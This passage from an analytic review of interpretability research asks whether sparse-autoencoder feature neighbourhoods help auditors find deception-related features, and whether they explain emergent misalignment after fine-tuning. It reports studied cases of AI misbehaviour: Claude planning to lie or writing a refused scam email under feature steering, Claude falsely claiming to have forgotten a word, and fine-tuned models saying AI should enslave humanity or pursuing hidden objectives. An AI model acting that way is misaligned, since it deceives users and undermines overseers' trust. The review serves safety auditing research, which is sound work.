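The third step is the calculation that psychologists apply to association norms, with features in place of words. It needs a correction for hubs, because walks from any seed will often reach a feature that is active in most texts. Dividing each feature's score by its average score over many random seeds would remove most of this bias.

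Suppose an SAE has 16,000 features and 40 of them, not counting the seed, are relevant to deception. If the seed's 20 nearest neighbours include 8 of those 40, relevant features make up 40 per cent of the list but only 0.25 per cent of the whole SAE. The list is then 160 times richer in relevant features than a random one would be on average, but it still misses 32 of the 40.

Now suppose those 8 features have 100 new neighbours between them, 10 of which are relevant. The auditors have now read 120 features and found 18 of the 40 relevant ones. They would have to read about 7,200 features at random to find as many. But only 10 per cent of the new features were relevant, and that share will probably keep falling as the walk moves away from the seed. The walk will also miss any relevant features that have no path from the seed.

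Real auditors wouldn't know that there were 40 to find. They could estimate the total from the overlap between two searches, as ecologists estimate a population by catching, marking and recatching animals. Suppose that searching the features' descriptions for words such as "lie" finds 15 relevant features. If the two searches are independent, the estimated total is

$$\frac{8\times15}{\text{number found by both}}$$

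An overlap of 3 gives the correct estimate, 40. But both searches probably favour the most obvious features, which would raise the overlap. If the overlap is 6, the estimate falls to 20, and the auditors would believe they had found 17 of 20 features when they had found 17 of 40. The 20 nearest neighbours would also have added only two features that the description search missed.

### How researchers found safety features in Claude 3 Sonnet

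Templeton and colleagues relied mainly on prompts to find features for particular concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. They ran a text about the concept through the model and read automatically generated descriptions of the most active features. When necessary, they filtered out grammar and punctuation features by using several prompts and keeping only the features that were active on all of them but not on contrasting prompts. Claude wrote some of these prompts, including examples of AIs pretending to be good. The researchers also ranked features by their estimated effect on the model's next word.

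The paper also reports finding some interesting features by looking at nearest neighbours. It doesn't say which, so we can't tell whether any of the safety-relevant ones came from a neighbour list.

Templeton and colleagues' searches found features including ones for backdoors in code, biological weapons, flattery, secrecy and sudden betrayal. They tested several by clamping, which means holding a feature at a chosen strength throughout a text. With the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed strength, Claude planned to lie to the user. With a feature for scam emails at ten times its highest, Claude wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write. The researchers caution that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

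"Scaling Monosemanticity" includes a case that is a good test of what a neighbour search might miss. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed it had, though it can't do this. The feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When they clamped that feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. The researchers say they might not have predicted that this feature would be involved.

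This is the same inner-conflict feature whose neighbourhood they mapped, and they describe no themes of lying or honesty there. Auditors starting from a deception feature might never have reached it, but a single prompt was enough to find it.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a similar search in GPT-2, using an SAE with about 131,000 features. The researchers wrote a prompt by hand and ranked features by their estimated effect on the model's choice between two sets of next words. They quickly found features for profanity and child sexual content. Clamping the profanity feature to negative values made the model swear much less.

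### Do safety features cluster?

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that safety-related features are neighbours. They trained SAEs on several models, including reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. They then mapped the decoder directions in two dimensions and report that safety-related features form clear clusters, with safe and unsafe features separate from each other.

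However, they had selected the features before they drew the map. Their data consisted of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. If *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are a feature's total strengths on the preferred and rejected answers, its score is

$$s=\frac{h^+-h^-}{h^++h^-+C}$$

where *C* is the average of *h*⁺ + *h*⁻ over all features. *C* prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If it is 10, a feature with totals of 30 and 10 scores 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.14. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety. Of the SAE's 16,384 features, 32 made the final set.

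The selection didn't use decoder directions, so it didn't guarantee that the features would cluster. But all these features respond to the same kinds of answer, and features that are active in the same texts tend to lie close together anyway. Shi and colleagues also don't report how many irrelevant features lie inside the clusters, which determines how much an auditor would have to read. Two-dimensional maps can also show clusters that don't exist in the original space.

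The division into safe and unsafe features is also doubtful. A positive score is supposed to mark a safe feature, but Shi and colleagues describe their top-ranked feature, which scored 0.59, as one for content that engages in or promotes harm. They list a feature for avoiding violence among the unsafe ones.

The 32 features matter to the reward models. The researchers used them to pick out the 5 per cent of training pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs, and retrained the model. The smaller model's score on a safety benchmark fell from 92 to 72, while swapping random pairs left it at about 93. The experiment did not use closeness between features.

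The same data could test a neighbour search. For each of the 32 features, researchers could list the 20 nearest neighbours in the full space and count how many of the other 31 appear. Each list would contain an average of about 0.04 of them by chance, so an average of even 2 would be roughly 50 times the chance rate.

### Adding neighbours to features already known

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) comes closest to testing whether neighbours are worth adding. Researchers who steer a model with many SAE features usually score each feature by how differently it responds to examples of wanted and unwanted output, then use the top scorers. Liu, Wang and Zou replaced some of the top scorers with near neighbours of the best features, and gave less weight to neighbours with lower cosine similarity.

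Replacing useful features with their neighbours raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of four scoring methods, two models (Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B) and three tasks, one of which was making text less toxic. The average gain was 1.4 percentage points and the largest was 4.5. The neighbours therefore seem to be slightly more useful than the features they replaced.

But every neighbour had to come from a pool of features that already scored fairly well on the labelled examples, so the method couldn't find anything the examples hadn't already helped to identify. Liu and colleagues also attribute the gains to feature splitting, which would mean that many of the neighbours were pieces of a concept the researchers had already named. The method might help auditors understand a known danger more fully, but it would be less likely to help them find a new one.

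Using groups of neighbours could also make the final step of the search more realistic. Templeton and colleagues suspect that they needed such extreme strengths because they raised one feature while the related features that normally rise with it stayed low. Raising several neighbours together might change the model's behaviour at strengths closer to normal.

### The auditing game

In 2025 researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged separate teams to identify it. According to Li and colleagues, one team succeeded quickly with the help of SAE features. The team prompted the model to show potentially concerning behaviour, noted which features became active, and then searched the training data for examples that activated the same features.

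Neither step uses the distance between features. Li and colleagues describe the game in only a few sentences, so the team may also have looked at neighbours, but the reported success came from prompts and access to the training data. This is good evidence that SAE features can help auditors, but it provides no evidence about whether neighbourhoods can.

### Current tools for finding features

In March 2026, Marcílio-Jr and Eler introduced Concept Explorer in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*. It lets people browse a map of all the features in an SAE. To demonstrate it, they had a language model describe each of 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small open model, and turned the descriptions into vectors. The tool uses random walks to choose landmarks, which are features that many walks pass through. Users see the landmarks first and can zoom in on the features around each one.

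Neighbours on this map have similar descriptions, but their decoder directions may be far apart. Zhang and Wang found only a moderate correlation between the two kinds of similarity. This is one reason for auditors to keep using decoder neighbours as well, which could lead them to a relevant feature whose description is vague or wrong. Marcílio-Jr and Eler's examples are features for punctuation, keyboard shortcuts and programming symbols, so they don't show whether the tool helps with safety.

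In *ESSI*, Baker (November 2026) presents a tool that finds SAE features for a concept the user names, in a model that generates images. The tool marks the part of each image that shows the concept, such as a bird, and ranks features by how much more active they are there than on other objects. It then looks for the smallest set of features, up to 64, that lets a simple classifier recognise the concept almost as well as it could with all of them. Baker reports that the tool needs thousands of times less computation than some alternatives. But people can only use it to look for concepts they have already thought of.

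### Are SAEs better at discovery than at control?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are especially good for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher couldn't have named the answer in advance, although the concept itself may be familiar. The inner-conflict feature would be unknown in this sense.

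They are responding to two large evaluations that made many researchers pessimistic about SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. This held even when examples were scarce or badly labelled. Wu and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied emotion words) tested 500 concepts and found that probes, prompting and two other simple methods detected them better than an SAE. Prompting and further training also steered the model better. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

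Peng and colleagues point out that all these tasks start with a concept someone has chosen. A probe has an advantage there, because an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the activations it came from. SAEs have done better when the task is to find the concept. In one project, researchers trained an SAE on news headlines, picked the features that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and turned those features into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the other methods they tried. A similar search through human preference data showed that people often preferred toxic answers, which matters for safety because developers train models on such data.

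The distinction is convincing, but it supports SAEs more than neighbour searches. The successful projects selected features by an outcome, such as clicks, human preferences or activity during a task. A neighbour search selects features by their resemblance to a known feature, which an unknown danger may not resemble.

Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable features do less damage in discovery, because researchers can check each lead directly. Those checks can rule out false leads, but they wouldn't find the 32 relevant features missing from the worked case's first list, since nothing would prompt anyone to check them.

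Dangers that nobody has named can also show up as unusual inputs. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) grouped safe prompts by their active SAE features and flagged any new prompt that differed too much from its nearest group, so the neighbourhoods here consist of prompts rather than features. They scored each method by how often it rated a random unsafe prompt as more suspicious than a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance. On six models, the better of their two methods scored between 0.79 and 0.94, while a probe trained on unsafe examples scored between 0.97 and 0.99. Doing without unsafe examples therefore lowered the scores noticeably, though there may be none to use for a new kind of danger.

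### Deception as a topic and as conduct

Even a successful neighbour search could find the wrong kind of feature. An auditor looking for features related to deception would usually learn more from others in the same category, such as flattery, evasion and pretending to be incompetent, than from associated topics such as fraud trials, spy fiction and magic tricks. But the Golden Gate Bridge neighbourhood suggests that shared context can matter more than shared category in determining which features are close. A random walk could easily go from deception to fraud and then to banking.

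A feature in a safety-relevant category may still represent other people's behaviour rather than the model's own. Most of the deception features that Templeton and colleagues list concern people fooling others, institutions misleading the public, or someone getting close to another person for an ulterior motive. The passages that most activate their betrayal feature include ones about a company changing its behaviour after a takeover and a prosecutor going back on a promise. The text used to train their SAE included no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. A feature's top passages can therefore show what it is about, but not whether it is active when Claude itself misleads someone.

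Features for a topic may not be near features for the model's own conduct. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the vectors for the two speakers' emotions were nearly perpendicular. If deception works the same way, features for a character's lies could be far from features for the model's own lies.

Auditors could separate the two by comparing four kinds of conversation:

| | The model is honest | The model misleads the user |
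|---|---|---|
| About deception | It summarises a spy novel accurately | It invents a false ending for the novel |
| About something else | It explains a recipe correctly | It claims to have tested the recipe |

A feature that represents the topic should be active in both conversations about the novel, while one that represents the model's own conduct should be active when the model invents the ending and when it claims to have tested the recipe. If suppressing this second feature makes the model more honest about both novels and recipes, the auditors have found a feature worth monitoring.

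### What a fair trial would measure

Researchers have no list of a real model's unknown dangers to check a method against, so they would have to plant some. They could give many copies of a model different hidden objectives, as in the auditing game, and have each auditor look for them with one method. Some auditors would search the neighbourhoods of a fixed set of seed features. Others would search feature descriptions, read the features active on targeted prompts, or question the model without looking inside it. All would get the same time and computation. Some objectives should be close to the seeds in meaning and others far from them, because a trial with only close ones would favour the neighbourhood search.

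The main measure would be how often each method identifies the hidden objective. The researchers should also record how much each auditor had to read, how many false leads they followed, and how often the neighbour search succeeded where the less demanding methods failed. Another group of auditors should get lists of random features that are active about as often as the real neighbours, since almost any list might give a good auditor ideas. The researchers should repeat the trial with SAEs trained from different random seeds, because many features don't recur from one seed to the next.

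Probes require labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a danger they haven't thought of. Auditors could build a probe once they suspected a particular danger, but the number of examples would matter a great deal. In seven cases where one or two examples were enough to find a useful feature, Templeton and colleagues also made a steering vector from the same examples. The vector worked about as well as the feature in two cases and failed in five. The researchers expect that vectors made from more data could match or beat the features.

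Plain questioning may be the hardest method to improve on. When Claude claimed to have forgotten the word, anyone who knew how the model worked could tell from the answer alone that this was false. The inner-conflict feature let the researchers change the answer, but they didn't need it to detect the lie.

A single game can't show which method is best. If auditors found the objective in 60 per cent of attempts using a neighbour search and 40 per cent using questioning, researchers would need about 97 attempts with each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Automated auditors could make that many attempts practical.

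## Does closeness to harmful features predict the side effects of fine-tuning?

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This can change behaviour that has nothing to do with the examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and the model also began to give harmful answers to questions that weren't about code, including that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Nature Asia (2026) reports in a Japanese summary of the paper that about 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers to a set of unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

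One proposed cause of the side effects of fine-tuning on insecure code is that features for such code lie close to harmful ones. If so, feature neighbourhoods could help developers predict which training data will have bad side effects.

### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features to see what had changed inside the model. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, picked out 1,000 features that had become more active, and steered the model with each one.

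Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, is active on the speech of morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature also gave early warning, becoming noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Six of the other nine features have some connection with sarcasm.

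Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the personas that would give such advice, because this makes the training examples more probable, and the model then also shows those personas' other habits. Closeness between features plays no part in this explanation. The researchers found the ten features by measuring what had changed. Searching one feature's neighbours might also have found some of the others, because the ten point in more similar directions than random features do, especially those for sarcasm.

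Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning made no more than 35 per cent misaligned in any of the models. How much fine-tuning strengthened a feature didn't predict how well that feature worked for steering.

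### Spillover to neighbouring features

In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) try to explain why training on narrow data strengthens harmful features. In their derivation, fine-tuning pushes the model's activations along the direction for insecure code, which also strengthens any toxic feature whose direction overlaps with it, in proportion to the inner product of the two directions. They call this gradient spillover.

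To test the idea, they fine-tuned five open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. For each model, they then chose SAE features for insecure code, secure code and toxicity. To find the code features, they showed the model samples of both kinds of code, each followed by a request to classify the sample, and recorded which features were active on the last token. The insecure-code features were the 100 that correlated best with the label "insecure", and they chose the secure-code features in the same way. The toxic features were the 100 that best separated texts with toxicity scores of at least 0.9 from texts with scores of at most 0.1. They measured closeness by averaging the highest cosines between the code features and the toxic features.

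They counted misaligned answers to eight questions, such as "What is your wish?". Before fine-tuning, none of the models gave any.

| Model | Insecure code: cosine to toxic features | Secure code: cosine to toxic features | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.209 | 0.047 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.044 | 63 | 16 |
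| Gemma-2-27B | 0.139 | 0.051 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.303 | 0.045 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.168 | 0.076 | 81 | 11 |

The insecure-code features were closer to the toxic ones in every model. In Gemma-2-2B, the features for incorrect health, career and legal advice were also closer, with cosines of 0.25 to 0.28, compared with about 0.05 for correct advice. Unrelated features would produce roughly 0.05 too, since Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions and the highest of 100 random cosines in that many dimensions averages about 0.05.

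The higher figures are clearly above chance, but they may not show that separate features are close. Minegishi and colleagues don't say whether any feature was in both the insecure and the toxic group, and such a feature would have a cosine of 1 with itself. If 17 of the 100 insecure-code features in Gemma-2-2B were also in the toxic group, and the rest were no closer to it than the secure-code features, the average would be 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.047, or 0.209. A general feature for "something is wrong here" could easily be in both groups. Fine-tuning would then strengthen a harmful feature directly, without spillover. The researchers could check their existing lists for overlap.

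### Does more closeness mean more misalignment?

Llama-3.1-8B has the highest cosine in the table but only about a third as many misaligned answers as Gemma-2-2B. Across all five models, the correlation between the insecure-code cosine and the number of misaligned answers is 0.03. Minegishi and colleagues report a strong correlation within the Gemma family, but three models would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. They don't discuss Llama. The models' SAEs differ in size and design, which affects cosines, so a comparison between families may not be meaningful.

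The results for secure code are a bigger problem. In Gemma-2-2B, secure-code features are no closer to toxic ones than chance, yet training on secure code produced 56 misaligned answers. Minegishi and colleagues note that the original study of emergent misalignment also found some misalignment after secure code. But spillover can't explain the 56 answers, so something else must produce misaligned answers in this model, and it may also account for some of the 97.

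The choice of toxic features is also doubtful. To check their meaning, the researchers listed the words that the selected features make more likely. At nearly every layer of Gemma-2-2B, these are largely swear words, along with insults such as "stupid". The researchers take this as confirmation that the features represent toxicity. But the misaligned answers they quote contain little swearing. They include a proposal to abolish taxes and start a cult, and a claim that women should not hold power. The words most closely aligned with OpenAI's toxic persona feature include "killing", "attackers" and "executions". A feature for swearing and one for a villain may be related, but either can be strongly active in a model without the other.

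The cosine similarities were highest in the early layers. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that low-level representations are the foundation for misalignment. But Vetter and colleagues looked at early, middle and late layers, and every feature that could cause misalignment when steered was in a middle layer. Early features often represent single words, so closeness in those layers may be a poor predictor of how a model behaves.

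Minegishi and colleagues' derivation assumes that each feature has the same encoder and decoder vector, which they present as a simplification that follows earlier work. The SAEs they used have separate encoders, so a toxic feature might not respond at all to the push from fine-tuning. The derivation is still reasonable as a description of the activation vector, which later layers use directly, without the SAE. To test spillover in the SAE's own features, they should have used the toxic features' encoder vectors in the comparison.

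Minegishi and colleagues found that the activations moved towards both the insecure and the toxic features during training, while misaligned answers became more common. Spillover predicts this, but so does any theory in which fine-tuning strengthens both features. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational and that they haven't tested the effect of changing the distance between features.

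### Removing the training data closest to toxic features

Their most practical result comes from filtering the training data. They mixed secure and insecure code, measured how close the model's activations on each sample were to the toxic directions, and removed the closest half of the samples. They then fine-tuned the model on the rest.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, Gemma-2-2B | Perplexity on insecure code, Gemma-2-2B | Misaligned answers, Gemma-2-9B |
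|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.705 | 62 |
| After removing a random half | 84 | 1.766 | 53 |
| After filtering by a language-model judge | 59 | 1.820 | (not tested) |
| After removing the half closest to toxic features | 57 | 1.760 | 27 |

In Gemma-2-2B, the filter reduced misaligned answers by 34.5 per cent, far more than random removal did. It beat the judge by only two answers, a difference well within chance. The judge was also a weak baseline, because its instructions were to look for violence, sexual content and criminal planning and to ignore code that was merely buggy. The 56 per cent reduction in Gemma-2-9B is more impressive.

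A simpler explanation may be that the filter just removes insecure code. Gemma-2-2B gave 57 misaligned answers after training on the filtered data, almost the same as the 56 it gave after training on secure code alone. But the filtered model predicted insecure code slightly better than a model trained on a random half of the mixture, and it should have done worse if it had seen hardly any insecure code. The filter may therefore be choosing the more harmful samples within the insecure code. To find out, the researchers would need to report how many insecure samples each method removed and add a baseline that removes samples by label.

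Even if the filter works, it doesn't test spillover. It measures how far a sample's activations point in toxic directions, and they could point that way simply because toxic features are active on that sample. In that case, the filter would work even if the directions for insecure code and toxicity were perpendicular.

### Other explanations

Several explanations build on the persona idea. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training data written in character produces stronger, more transferable misalignment than data that is merely wrong. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports a similar view but notes that the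 evidence for the character account is correlational, because it doesn't include steering or removing features.

If fine-tuning on different datasets selects the same persona, it should change the model in similar ways. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that fine-tuning on different harmful tasks moved the weights in fairly similar directions, and that models with weights partway between those of two fine-tuned models were still broadly misaligned.

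The similarity has limits, however. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3 per cent. This is strong evidence against a single misalignment direction shared by all datasets, though it is consistent with several harmful personas, or with spillover onto different harmful features.

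Li, Dai and colleagues offer an explanation based on closeness between prompts rather than features. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations on each test prompt were from the average for the training prompts. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer that gave the best result, and both choices make the correlation stronger. Distance also did not predict what happened when they added random tokens to a prompt. Still, the result helps explain which questions get harmful answers. It uses dense activations, so it isn't evidence about feature neighbourhoods. The explanation could be true alongside those based on spillover or personas.

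In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that, in most cases, the better a model had learned its narrow training data, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried let a model learn the data equally well with clearly less misalignment. A prompt's activations before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in later alignment scores. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training and test prompts in similar directions, especially when the two sets of activations had overlapped beforehand. These results suggest that the model learns a way of responding and applies it wherever the training data doesn't train it to respond differently. That could happen even if insecure-code features didn't lie near toxic ones.

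Misalignment after fine-tuning on secure code may need a separate explanation. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even harmless fine-tuning can damage safety training. The changes to the weights may at first be perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the loss then turns them into those directions. The claim is about the geometry of weights, so the effect wouldn't necessarily be visible in SAE features.

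A result from Vetter and colleagues is also hard to explain by spillover. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. If slightly strengthening a harmful feature through a neighbour is enough to cause misalignment, training on text that activates the feature itself should be at least as effective. The result isn't decisive, because training on villain stories changes a model's features little if the model already predicts them well. But it suggests that the form of the data matters as well as its meaning.

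Surface differences between datasets can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a misaligned model seemed to recover after about 40 good examples and then resist further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

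Researchers could start by checking whether spillover is large enough to explain the side effects. Suppose fine-tuning raises an insecure-code feature by 2 on unrelated questions, and that feature's direction has an inner product of 0.2 with a toxic feature's encoder vector. Spillover from the insecure-code feature then adds 0.4 to the toxic feature. If the toxic feature rises by 3 and the other features together contribute little, most of the increase has another cause. The calculation requires only an SAE and the models from before and after fine-tuning.

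A stronger test would intervene during training. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same insecure code:

1. In the first copy, they remove the part of the insecure-code features' contribution that points in toxic directions, but let the toxic features rise for any other reason.
2. In the second, they leave the overlap alone but stop the toxic features from rising by more than the overlap predicts.

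If spillover is the cause, only the second copy should become misaligned. If fine-tuning selects a persona directly, only the first should. If both copies become misaligned, the cause probably lies outside the chosen features. The researchers would also need a control in which they remove equally large parts in random directions. They should choose the harmful features by their effects on behaviour instead of by toxicity scores. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a suitable method, which separates features that cause misalignment from those that merely accompany it.

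### Could human associations have predicted it?

Minegishi and colleagues suggest that features for insecure code and hostile language are close because the two occur together in text. Their example is informal online forums, where discussions of bad practices such as overly broad file permissions often include emotional or unsafe language. That would make the link associative, but they offer this explanation as an intuition and give no counts. Researchers could test it on an open collection of web text by checking whether insecure code appears near hostile language more often than secure code does.

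The forum explanation doesn't extend easily to incorrect advice. The bad health and legal advice in the training data is calm and polite, yet its features were closer to the toxic features than those for insecure code were. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on incorrect advice caused similar amounts of misalignment in all eight subjects, including maths and car maintenance, while correct advice on the same subjects caused none. An association between a subject and hostility would apply to the correct advice too, so it doesn't explain this difference. The harmful datasets all contain examples of giving people bad help, and this shared conduct looks more like a category than an association.

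Human association norms would therefore probably have been a poor guide. They record people's responses to single words, and "insecure" is more likely to make people think of shyness than of file permissions. Norms might do better with "evil numbers", another dataset that can cause emergent misalignment. A model instructed to be malicious generated its number sequences, which include 666 and 13, and many people would associate these with the devil or bad luck.

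Other number sequences have no such link. Minegishi and colleagues mention an experiment in which one model, told that it liked owls, generated arbitrary numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. They suggest that the numbers may lie near owl features. If so, human associations would not predict this neighbourhood.

A fair test would use whole examples instead of single words. People could read samples from many training sets, both good and bad, and say what kind of person would write them and what else that person might do. Researchers would collect these answers before fine-tuning any models, then check whether the answers or the feature cosines better predicted misalignment. If the answers predicted the results well but people's word associations did not, knowledge of character would be a better guide than closeness in semantic memory.
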